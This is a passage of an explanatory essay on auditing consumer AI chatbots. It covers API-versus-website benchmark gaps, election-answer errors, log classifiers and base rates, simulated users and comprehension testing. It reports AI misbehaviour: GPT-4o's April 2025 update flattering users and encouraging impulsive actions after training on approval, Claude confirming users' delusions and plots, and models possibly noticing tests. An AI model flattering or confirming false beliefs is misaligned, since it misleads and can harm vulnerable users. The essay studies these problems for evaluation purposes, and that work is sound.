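Suppose a user of the invented chatbot types "can I take more for my headache". Before the message reaches the model, the app adds hidden instructions, called a system prompt, which might tell it to keep replies short and never diagnose. A memory feature may add that the user mentioned a cold remedy last week. A search step fetches the label text, or web pages if the product is a general chatbot. Software called a router may choose which of several models answers, perhaps sending questions that look simple to a cheaper one. After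 the model replies, a safety filter may block or replace the reply. The company can change any of these steps without telling anyone.

In *Caught in the Cascade*, Neumann and Singh argue that auditors tend to examine either the underlying model or the finished application and miss the "middle layers" between them. In their hypothetical example, a user tells a mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. The memory layer retrieves earlier messages about deadlines and late nights, the chatbot's therapeutic guidelines then lead it to treat the message as a workplace problem, and the safety filter escalates it as potential burnout. Each component might pass its own test, but nobody oversees the combined effect, because the model's developer, the company that builds on it and the user each control some of the settings and see little of the rest.

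### The same prompts sent both ways

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the layers matter, which Neumann and Singh do not. The Stanford researchers sent identical prompts to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families, through both the API and the public website. Six of their nine benchmarks cover general abilities such as school mathematics, and the other three test social bias, sycophancy and factual reliability. They cut the six general benchmarks from 28,659 questions to the 858 most informative. They sent every question they used to each version five times between March and May 2026.

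Many things could make the two sets of answers differ for uninteresting reasons, and most of the work went into excluding them:

| Possible cause of a false difference | What the researchers did | What they could not exclude |
|---|---|---|
| The company routes some accounts to other models | Used one network and one subscription tier per provider | Undisclosed routing and experiments on users |
| The app personalizes its answers | Turned off memory and history, and opened a new chat for every question | Signals from the session itself |
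| The app searches the web | Turned off tools in ChatGPT and Claude, and told Gemini not to search | A Gemini model that searches anyway |
| The model changes during the study | Submitted each question to the API and the website within seconds | Different model versions behind the two |
| The website formats its answers differently | Stripped answers to plain text and graded them all the same way | Occasional grading errors |

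The seven systems scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on their websites, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 6 points. All seven did worse on the website, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) and 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). The API scores of GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 differed by about 4.5 points, so changing the access route affected scores about as much as changing the model version. Results were also slightly less consistent on the websites, where two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

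Individual results varied far more than the average suggests. The sycophancy benchmark pairs a person's account of a conflict with a version that reverses who was in the wrong, and a model that sides with the writer both times fails the item. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points lower on this benchmark through the website than through the API. On some other benchmarks, scores were higher through the website. Rankings could change too. On the social bias test, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%). Rankings carried over well when scores were far apart, but hardly at all on a general knowledge test where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%. A buyer choosing between close competitors would therefore learn little from an API ranking.

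The differences between the API and the website would matter little if an auditor could remove them by changing the API's settings, so Wang and colleagues tested several changes. For five of the systems, they added publicly circulating versions of the companies' system prompts. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the website's, but the average gap in accuracy, regardless of which was more accurate, only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. On two benchmarks, they also varied the settings that control randomness, which had no significant effect on accuracy in any of eight tests. Changing how long the model could reason had an effect in one of eight tests.

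The experiment does not identify the cause of the difference. The circulating prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the companies may run different versions of a model behind the API and the website. An auditor who only wants to know what the public receives does not need to know the cause. A more serious limitation is that the researchers had to switch off memory and, where they could, search, which many people leave on. They also used exam-style questions instead of ordinary conversations. The 3.4-point difference is therefore good evidence that API scores do not transfer reliably, but a poor estimate of the difference a typical user would notice, and subtracting it from an API score would not reliably predict how an app will do.

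Testing the app directly is slow. To avoid overloading the websites, the researchers sent no more than 150 questions in three hours. At that pace, asking 500 questions ten times each would take 100 hours. A company's terms of use may also forbid automated testing. As a compromise, an auditor of the invented chatbot could run the full benchmark through the API and put a random sample of the same questions to the app. If the results differ, the auditor should report the app's results as the evidence about the public product.

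### A dispute over election answers

If an auditor skips that step, the company can easily dispute the findings. In the autumn of 2026, before the US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven AI products questions about 63 close races. The researchers copied the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The nonprofit judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On these questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

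NPR covered the test in November 2026 in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web interface.

The objection was legitimate, since the Stanford results show that a model's score can change considerably depending on how testers access it. But those results do not support the assumption that the public version would have done better, because it usually did worse in the Stanford comparison, although with search mostly off. Anthropic's own test had found that two earlier Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of more than 600 prompts about the midterms. That is a reason to expect current information in the answers, but a search can return an old page, and the figures do not measure how many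 answers were right.

The nonprofit's second test, on the website, addresses the objection directly, but the strength of its evidence depends on how many answers the researchers checked. If they found ten errors in 30 answers, the result would match "one in three", but the true error rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 53%. With 100 errors in 300 answers, the range would narrow to about 28% to 39%.

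In 2024, a Meta spokesman raised the same objection to an earlier election test, calling its findings "meaningless" because they did not exactly mirror what a person would experience with a chatbot (Fortune, 2024). Auditors can expect this objection whenever they publish unwelcome API results about a consumer product.

The election project also recorded a type of error that arises outside the model. In October 2026, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had invented survey data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) counts 869 answers, in 15 of the 63 races, that had quoted the firm's figures. Most of these answers cited poll-collecting websites that had accepted the numbers as real. Gemini repeated them in 13 answers and Copilot in 298. Wedgewood published its first poll only in June 2026, so a test of the models without search would probably have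 missed the problem.

The user's account can also affect the results. States United's *AI and Elections* describes a test of the public products through a free ChatGPT account, Google's AI in a private browsing session, and a Google account with a history of election-skeptic browsing. The products were inconsistent in directing voters to their state's official election website under every condition, so a company would find it harder to dismiss the result as a quirk of one setup. The model may still detect that it is being tested, whichever account the auditor uses.

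### Counting behavior in real conversations

Conversations that people have for their own reasons avoid that problem, and they include the untidy questions that auditors rarely write. Companies hold millions of these conversations, too many for a person to read, and users would not want anyone reading them. The companies therefore run classifiers, programs that label each conversation. The classifier is often a language model with a written instruction, such as to decide whether the assistant has called the user by a pet name.

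*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used 25 such classifiers to look for emotional use of the product. Five broad ones checked for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, dependence and problematic use. Twenty narrower ones checked for particular behaviors, such as a user seeking support, and ran only if a related broad classifier had given a positive result. This saved a lot of computing because most conversations have little emotional content. The researchers, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading the text.

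They focused on people who talked to ChatGPT by voice, both a random sample and "power users" who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice mode on at least one day. Among roughly 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the majority rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. An average across all users would have hidden the top tenth, in whose conversations emotional cues appeared regularly. For a few users, these cues appeared in more than half of their conversations.

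The researchers had checked each classifier against only a small set of examples, but they also had survey responses from about 400 power users. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. This modest check of convergent validity suggests that the classifiers detect something real about how people relate to the product, though it does not show how often they mislabel individual conversations.

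Anthropic has searched its logs for conversations that might weaken a person's autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines someone as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on their potential for each kind of distortion. For example, an assistant that fails to correct a mistaken statistic has mild potential to distort the user's view of reality, while one that confirms a delusion has severe potential. The researchers also grouped summaries of the conversations to find what typically happened in them.

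The sample was 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than about software (below 1%). In one group of conversations, users asked what to say to a romantic partner, received complete messages with advice on when to send them, and came back for more. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting reality, if the rate were the same.

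### When most alarms are false

Such low rates are hard to measure, because even a very accurate classifier can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose that 0.15% of a chatbot's users are in a mental health crisis. A classifier catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.5% of everyone else (its specificity). For a million users, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
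|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not in crisis | 4,993 | 993,507 | 998,500 |
| Total | 6,343 | 993,657 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 6,343 flagged users, or 21%, are in crisis. A company that published the share of users flagged would report 0.63%, more than four times the true rate. Catching every user in crisis would raise the 21% only to 23%, because few were missed. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would raise that share to 57%.

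Establishing a specificity that high takes a lot of human checking. If clinicians reviewed 1,000 users who were not in crisis and found that the classifier had wrongly flagged five, they would estimate its specificity at 99.5%, but the true figure could plausibly lie between 98.8% and 99.8%. The share of flagged users who are really in crisis could then range from about 10% to 46%.

Whether 21% is good enough depends on how the company responds to a flag. Showing a crisis line number would give nearly 5,000 people a message they did not need, but that harm is small compared with the benefit of reaching 1,350 who might need it. The same error rate would be intolerable if the company called the police.

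Heavy users also get more chances to be flagged by mistake. If the 99.5% applies to each conversation and errors are independent, someone with 20 conversations in a month has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.995<sup>20</sup>). A company that counted everyone ever flagged would find more apparent crises among its heaviest users even if they were no worse off than anyone else. Phang and colleagues avoid this by calculating the share of each person's conversations that a classifier flags. They note a similar bias in classifiers that examine every message, since long conversations contain more messages. For the ChatGPT logs, they had the classifiers judge each conversation as a whole.

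The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's 0.076%. If the classifier wrongly rated 0.05% of conversations as severe, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of that figure. The published validation doesn't rule this out. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's, but this would include any conversation that a person called moderate and the classifier called severe. The initial screening also made errors in the other direction, dropping about a tenth of the conversations that should have gone on to the full rating. I would trust the large contrast between relationships and software more than the exact rate of severe cases.

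### What the log leaves out

Even perfect classification would establish only what the user and the chatbot wrote. Suppose the hypothetical chatbot gives a wrong dose and the user types "ok thanks". The log would not show whether the user believed the answer, ignored it after checking the packet, or asked only out of curiosity.

Sharma and colleagues say they mainly measure the potential for disempowerment. They usually can't tell whether, for example, a message to a partner goes against the sender's values, because people seldom spell out their values to a chatbot. The researchers did search for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user returning to say of a message Claude had drafted, "it wasn't me." They found signs that users had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that users had taken actions they regretted in 0.018%. They regard these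 figures as a probable lower bound, because someone who regrets following advice may never come back to say so. But false alarms inflate the figures, and at rates this low they could outnumber the missed cases.

Logs also do not show what would have happened without the product. In one group of Anthropic's conversations, users described elaborate plots against them and Claude repeatedly confirmed these, sometimes over more than 30 exchanges. Claude may well have made matters worse, but the users arrived with suspicions, and the logs do not show how those would have developed if Claude had pushed back or if the users had talked to nobody.

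The problem also affects comparisons between groups of users. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most of the emotional classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations. Voice itself may not be the cause, because people choose whether to speak or type, and someone who wants company may be more likely to speak. Alongside the log study, Phang and colleagues ran a four-week trial that randomly assigned people to voice or text. In that trial, the classifiers for the assistant's messages flagged text conversations more often.

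Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Anthropic found that moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common during 2025 in conversations that users had rated, especially after May, when new Claude models came out. The increase could be due to the new models, a change in who submits ratings, or users coming to trust AI more, and the researchers do not claim to know which.

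### Approval, engagement and the GPT-4o update

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath an answer give companies one sign of what users thought of it. In Anthropic's data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline, which suggests that the people most at risk of being misled were more satisfied than average.

OpenAI had already relied on users' approval when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. It began to withdraw the update three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in offline evaluations, which the company runs without users. A small number of users had also tried it in an A/B test, which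 compares two versions of a product on different groups of people, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

None of the offline evaluations OpenAI used to approve the release specifically measured sycophancy, so good results on them were no evidence about it. The A/B test had a stronger design, since an A/B test is a randomized trial if the company assigns users to versions at random. But it measured users' approval, and OpenAI needed to know whether the update was good for them. Because people tend to like flattery, a larger A/B test would have measured approval more precisely without answering that question.

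In the update, OpenAI had also trained the model partly on approval, by adding a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B test was therefore less independent than it looked, because a model trained partly to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers have improved.

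Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that this is a predictable result of training on immediate preferences. A rater or user can say at once which answer they prefer, but regret or progress towards a goal may take weeks to appear, and companies seldom follow up. The problem is smaller for requests such as fixing code, where the user can soon see whether the answer worked. It is greatest for advice about relationships and hard decisions, where what people want to hear often differs from what would help them.

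Engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product, has the same defect, and it can also rise when answers are worse. Someone who asks the invented chatbot about paracetamol and gets a clear answer may close the app after 20 seconds, while someone who gets a confusing answer may send six more messages. The confusing answer would then score higher on the usual measures of engagement. Frequent use can mean that a product is valuable or that people have come to depend on it, and a count of messages cannot distinguish the two.

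There is still a case for taking users' approval seriously, because adults are entitled to decide what kind of help they want. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings might reflect a genuine wish to defer to the AI. Anderson and colleagues, who do not want companies to overrule users, propose an optional mode for long-term well-being in which the assistant may disagree but must give its reasons and leave the final decision to the user.

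Ratings also help find faults. If many users of the invented chatbot give a thumbs-down to replies about children's doses, a pharmacist should read those replies. A thumbs-up for "yes, two more tablets should be fine" is weak evidence of safety, because the user may have wanted that answer and forgotten about the cold remedy.

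## Simulated users as substitutes for people

Conversation logs exist only after people have started using a product. Before any real parent relies on its chatbot, a company can use a simulated user to test how the chatbot handles a confused parent, as the ImpactBench researchers did. The test's relevance to real parents depends on how closely the model playing the parent behaves like one. In 2026, several research teams checked how closely models behave like people by giving both the same tasks.

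### How a simulated-user test runs

The tester first writes instructions for the simulated user. For the invented chatbot, these might describe a persona (a tired mother who types short messages), a goal (to find out whether she can give her feverish four-year-old paracetamol now) and a fact to mention only if the chatbot asks (she gave him a cold syrup two hours ago). A script then passes messages between the two models. It needs a stopping rule, such as ending the conversation when the mother writes an agreed phrase or after ten turns, because the models may otherwise keep exchanging thanks. A program or an automated grader then scores the transcript, for example by checking whether the chatbot asked about other medicines and whether the mother settled on the right dose.

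τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for customer service agents, works this way. Its agents are language models that can look up and change records in the database of a shop or an airline. The simulated customer receives a task, such as returning one item from an order, and the agent has to complete it without breaking the company's rules. The agent passes if the database ends in the one correct state and its messages contain the required information.

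The main attraction of simulated users is that they cost less than human participants. A usability study with five participants can cost $10,000 to $50,000, according to *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025).

The supply of simulated customers is also practically unlimited. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes a system with about 8.3 billion persona records for testing chatbots, apps, websites and surveys. In a controlled test, models playing these personas correctly showed or suppressed an assigned behavior in 366 of 400 trials (91.5%). This is evidence that the models follow instructions, but a model told to be impatient may be impatient in a way that no real customer is. The paper recommends human studies before anyone applies the results to real populations.

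### Customers who are too easy to serve

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested τ-bench's simulated customers in two ways. The first test kept OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. On the 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that switched simulators between two releases could mistake that 9-point difference for an improvement in its agent.

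The researchers then recruited people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. They had set a task's level by how many of five runs the agent passed with GPT-4o as the customer, from none for the hardest tasks to all five for the easiest. With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the simulated average of 50% across the six levels. But the simulation underestimated the agent's success at some levels and overestimated it at others. The agent succeeded in 30.8% of people's attempts at the hardest tasks, compared with 0% in simulation, and in 39.0% of their attempts at tasks where the simulated rate was 60%. The average size of the gap across the levels, regardless of direction, was 15.1 percentage points.

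Some of that gap would probably appear even with a perfect simulator. If the agent's true success rate on a task is one in five, it has a 33% chance (0.8<sup>5</sup>) of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the hardest group. But this effect cannot explain differences between groups of participants, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated runs.

Among US participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap from the simulation was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The difference in success remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI, but they recruited by race and dialect together, so they cannot separate the effects of the two. A simulation with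 one kind of customer would have hidden this disparity because it produces a single success rate. The simulation was also inaccurate for Indian participants. Among people under 35, it was off by 18.9 points for both Indians and speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Simulated customers also led to different kinds of failure. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone in 62.2% of the conversations with people and 40% of those with simulated customers. A developer relying on the simulation would spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping people who misunderstand or leave things out.

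In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, with 451 people, 31 simulators and all 165 of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. The agent, this time GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one.

The transcripts suggest why. Very short messages made up 29% of people's turns but only 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. A person might open by asking for help with a return, while a simulated customer tended to give a name, an email address and an order number at once. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. When something went wrong, simulated customers often suggested another approach, while a person would complain.

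Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of how closely simulated users resemble people, covering conversational behavior, task outcomes and ratings of the service, into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Models with greater general ability were not reliably better simulators. In a small trial, a persona prompt based on the study's findings made some of GPT-5-mini's behavior more human but lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6.

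Simulated customers also rated the service too generously. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did, by 55% of the scale for how human it seemed and by 18% overall, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. τ-bench's automatic score did not match people's opinions any better. Participants thought that 70.6% of the conversations that received a failing score had succeeded, though a customer cannot see whether the agent has changed the wrong record.

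Cooperative simulated users would hide the invented chatbot's main problem, which is that some users don't mention the cold remedy. In the earlier example, 75% of users asked a complete question and the chatbot answered 96% of those correctly, so 72% of users received the right answer. If 98% of simulated users mentioned the cold remedy unprompted, 94% would receive the right answer in the test. Redesigning the chatbot to ask about other medicines would then appear to make almost no difference.

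Both τ-bench studies are limited because their participants played customers from a written task and had no order of their own to return. Each comparison with people also used only one agent, so neither study shows whether simulated customers would rank several agents correctly, which many developers want to know. The bias also appeared outside customer service, in the Oxford experiment on medical advice, where simulated patients did better than the real participants.

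### Predicting when people rely on an answer

Some testers want a simulated user to predict a person's decision, without any conversation. Wang and Hu tried this in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026), using Rel-A.I., an experiment in which people saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Rel-A.I.'s published results include 15 reliance rates, one for each combination of five subjects and three degrees of certainty in the AI's wording. Wang and Hu put the same 90 questions to openly available models with up to 72 billion parameters.

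In the main comparisons, the best of these proxies, Mistral Small, differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. For example, when the AI sounded certain about a legal question, people relied on it 83.3% of the time, while Mistral Small did so 33.4% of the time. One very small model never relied on the AI.

A proxy that gets the rates wrong can still get the differences between them right, and a designer may only need to know in which subjects people rely on AI most. Wang and Hu therefore compared every pair of subjects at the same degree of certainty, using as a benchmark a rule that assumes no difference between subjects. With confident wording, people relied on the AI 6.8 points more often in mathematics than in law, so the rule was off by 6.8 points for that pair. Its average error over all 30 pairs was 4.6 points, while Mistral Small's was 8.3. No proxy beat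 the rule in either of the two main protocols. The model that never relied on the AI tied with the rule because it also showed no differences.

With personas that varied the described user's knowledge and habits, one small model's average error on the rates fell from 37.8 points to 20.0, but its error on the differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2.

The larger models did better at ranking conditions. Qwen 72B's 15 rates had a rank correlation of 0.87 with people's, mainly because both relied on the AI much more when it sounded certain. The human data came from only 50 people, and Wang and Hu did not test any of the leading commercial models, which might do better. A company that wants to use one to simulate users would still need to compare it with people first.

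### Digital twins

One possible remedy is to give the model more information about the person it is simulating. A digital twin is a model of a real individual, built from that person's earlier answers or interviews. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

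On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. Models given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins were somewhat better than the demographic models at predicting which people would give higher answers than others, but the average correlation was still only about 0.20.

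Twins built from the same data had looked much better in an earlier test, where they were 88% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers. That test did not compare the twins with models given only demographics, so it could not show how much the 500 answers added to their accuracy.

The twins' error in estimating a whole group's average answer was about as large as the error from surveying ten people. Recruiting more people would reduce the survey's error, but adding more twins would not remove an error they all share.

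### Predicting the results of experiments

Simulated respondents have a better record at predicting which of several messages will have the largest effect. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85, which matched or beat human forecasters. The later published version, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, reports that the correlation stayed high for studies that had not appeared by GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model was not simply recalling results. In a second set of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

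A high correlation does not show that the predicted effects are the right size. Suppose three new warnings in the invented chatbot would raise the share of users who check ingredients by 2, 4 and 6 points, and a simulation predicts 4, 8 and 12. The correlation would be perfect, but every prediction would be double the real effect. Bickley, an economist at QUT in Australia, notes that GPT-4's predictions were about twice as large as the real effects. Halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of participants needed to detect it, so a researcher who relied on the simulation to plan a human study would recruit about a quarter of the people required.

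Cui and colleagues ran another large test, covering 156 experiments in psychology and management. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the experiments' main effects. However, the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. At those rates, a significant simulated result would be almost no evidence that an effect exists, because the models produce one about as often when the human experiment found no significant effect.

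Both percentages are maximums and may come from different models. Some of the original studies may also have been too small to detect a real effect. Even so, quoting the 81% without the 83% would be misleading. One likely cause is that simulated answers tend to vary less than people's, so even a small difference can pass a significance test.

Simulations reproduce interactions, where an effect differs between groups or circumstances, less reliably than main effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that simulations in the work by Cui and colleagues reproduced 46% to 63% of interactions. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), which covers 133 findings about the media, reports 27% for interactions and 76% for main effects. Interactions are hard to replicate with people too, but auditors often need to test them,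 for example to find out whether a warning works less well for people with low literacy.

Model size seems to help more in experiments and surveys than in simulated conversations. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), the largest Qwen model reproduced seven of nine laboratory experiments on business decisions, and a much smaller one reproduced three. Participants in these experiments and surveys give a single response to a described situation, which is easier to imitate than a customer who gets confused over ten turns.

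### Substitution, screening and calibration

Hullman and colleagues distinguish three ways of using simulated participants. In the first, validate-then-simulate, a researcher shows that simulated and human answers agree in one setting, then uses simulated answers alone in a related one. For example, the company behind the invented chatbot might find that simulated readers understand five medicine labels about as well as people do, then test the next fifty with simulated readers alone. Hullman and colleagues argue that this approach cannot support a firm conclusion about people, however closely the simulated and human answers agreed at first.

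They set two conditions for a valid substitution. First, the model must not have been trained on the material used to validate it, or on related material to which the researcher wants to generalize. Otherwise, its answers may match people's only because it is reproducing them from its training data. Outsiders can rarely check this for the largest commercial models, because their makers seldom release the training data.

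The second condition is that the model's errors must not distort the comparison the researcher wants to make. Suppose a company compares an old label with a new one, and 60% of people understand each. If simulated readers score 65% on the old label and 75% on the new, the company would report a ten-point improvement that does not exist. To find out whether the simulation is equally wrong about both labels, the company would have to test both with people, which would leave little need for the simulation.

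Taken strictly, this argument would also rule out much ordinary measurement. Pharmacists who check an automated grader on one set of replies and then use it on the next are also generalizing from a validation sample. But they can regularly grade a few new replies themselves to see whether the error rates have changed. A company that stops testing with people has no such check, and simulated users' errors are known to change with the model, the task and the group of people. Human studies also have errors, and ten volunteers may give a worse estimate than a good simulation. But a researcher can calculate the volunteers' sampling error, while the simulation's error remains unknown until someone compares its results with those from people.

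The second approach, simulate-then-validate, uses the simulation to choose what to test with people. The company might simulate twenty warnings and test the top three with participants. If one of the three is ineffective, the company wastes some effort but doesn't wrongly conclude that the warning works. The simulation can still get small effects wrong. In one set of 12 simulated effects that Hullman and colleagues describe, the model predicted the right direction for ten, and both failures were among the smaller effects. It is harder to notice when the simulation ranks a good warning last, because nobody will test that warning with people. Also testing one or two randomly chosen low-ranked warnings would help the company detect this.

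Statistical calibration combines human and simulated data. Researchers collect human and simulated answers to the same questions, estimate the model's error, and use that estimate to correct a larger set of simulated answers. Under stated assumptions, the simulated answers add no systematic bias even if the model predicts people poorly. However, the gains in precision have been modest. In a study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. At best, then, about 78 simulated decisions added as much precision as one human decision. That could still be worthwhile when participants are expensive. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software to help researchers divide a budget between human participants and model predictions.

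### Uses that hold up, and a checklist

A simulated user does not have to be realistic to expose a fault. If a chatbot tells a simulated mother to give her child a double dose, a pharmacist can confirm the danger without knowing how many real mothers would ask the same thing. Models can also inspect an interface directly, without imitating a user. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4 screenshots of two apps and ten standard design principles. It found 73% of the usability problems in one app and 77% in the other, while five experienced evaluators together found 57% and 63%. GPT-4 was weaker at finding problems that involved several screens.

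Simulated respondents are also useful for piloting a questionnaire. They can reveal an ambiguous question, or an answer that leads to the wrong follow-up, before the researchers pay any participants. But if every simulated respondent interprets a question as intended, that is weak evidence that people will.

Using simulated users to rank designs is also reasonable, as long as real people test the leading candidates before the company chooses one. Bickley reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than either alone, so a designer's own ranking is worth keeping alongside the simulation's.

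Stronger claims need closer examination. Suppose the company announces that nine in ten users get the right dose, according to its simulation. Someone judging that claim should ask:

1. Is the claim about the product's replies or about people? A success rate among users needs evidence from users.
2. Which model played the user, and does the result hold when another model takes its place?
3. When did the simulated users reveal important facts? Reading twenty transcripts may show that they volunteer details that people leave out.
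4. Have people done the same tasks with the same product? Zhou and colleagues suggest a smaller human study that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard tasks.
5. Did those people include the groups that will use the product, and did the company report results for each group?
6. Did the comparison with people check the quantity in the claim? A correct ranking does not validate the size of an effect, and a correct average does not validate a difference between groups.
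7. Does the simulation beat a simple alternative, such as assuming no difference or using demographics alone?
8. How often does the simulation find an effect where people show none?
9. Could the model have seen the human results during training?
10. Who scored the conversations? Simulated users tend to rate a service more favorably than people do.

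## Testing whether people understand AI answers

A simulated reader can only predict how people will understand an answer. To test comprehension, researchers have to show people the answer and ask them about it. Comprehension is what a person can correctly find, restate and apply after reading, which differs from feeling that one has understood. Readability formulas, which rely on features such as sentence length, measure neither.

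Methods for testing comprehension are older than chatbots. For two decades, drug companies in Europe have tested whether patients understand their leaflets, and companies in advertising disputes survey consumers about what they take an advertisement to mean.

### Designing the study

Suppose a user reads in the invented chatbot's reply that adults may take up to eight 500 mg paracetamol tablets in 24 hours, and that paracetamol in other products counts toward the limit. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers write down that a reader of this reply should understand what the daily maximum is and that a cold remedy can use up part of it.

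They then recruit people like the product's users, including people with low literacy, who are easily missed by online surveys because these require a good deal of reading. Researchers sometimes test the wrong people. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) excluded 18 papers because the participants lacked relevant knowledge, as when people without medical training evaluated a system for predicting breast cancer. The company with the invented chatbot is more likely to test it on people who know too much, its own pharmacists.

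Participants should see the reply in the real app, on a phone, because a warning that is obvious in a document may sit below the edge of a small screen. If everyone has to read the same reply, the researchers can fix its text in a working copy of the app. They then ask people to find, restate and apply the information:

| Task | Question | Correct answer in the key | Mistakes to count separately |
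|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Where does the reply give the most you can take in a day? | Points to the sentence about eight tablets | Points to another number |
| Restate | What does it say about other medicines, in your own words? | Paracetamol in other products counts toward the limit | "Never mix medicines" |
| Apply | You have had six cold capsules today, each with 500 mg of paracetamol. How many 500 mg tablets could you still take? | Two | Eight (dangerous), none (cautious) |

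After each question, participants rate how sure they are. Someone who is certain the answer is "eight" is in more danger than someone who gives the same answer but would check with a pharmacist. Two people then score the responses against an answer key, without knowing which version of the reply each participant read. The researchers write the key in advance so that they cannot relax it after seeing the results.

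A score of 70% on the last question means little by itself, because some people who understood the reply will have got the arithmetic wrong. The researchers therefore randomly assign participants to read the current reply, a new wording or the printed leaflet, and compare the groups' scores. Adding a group that reads none of these would show how many people already knew the answer or guessed it.

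### What twenty readers can show

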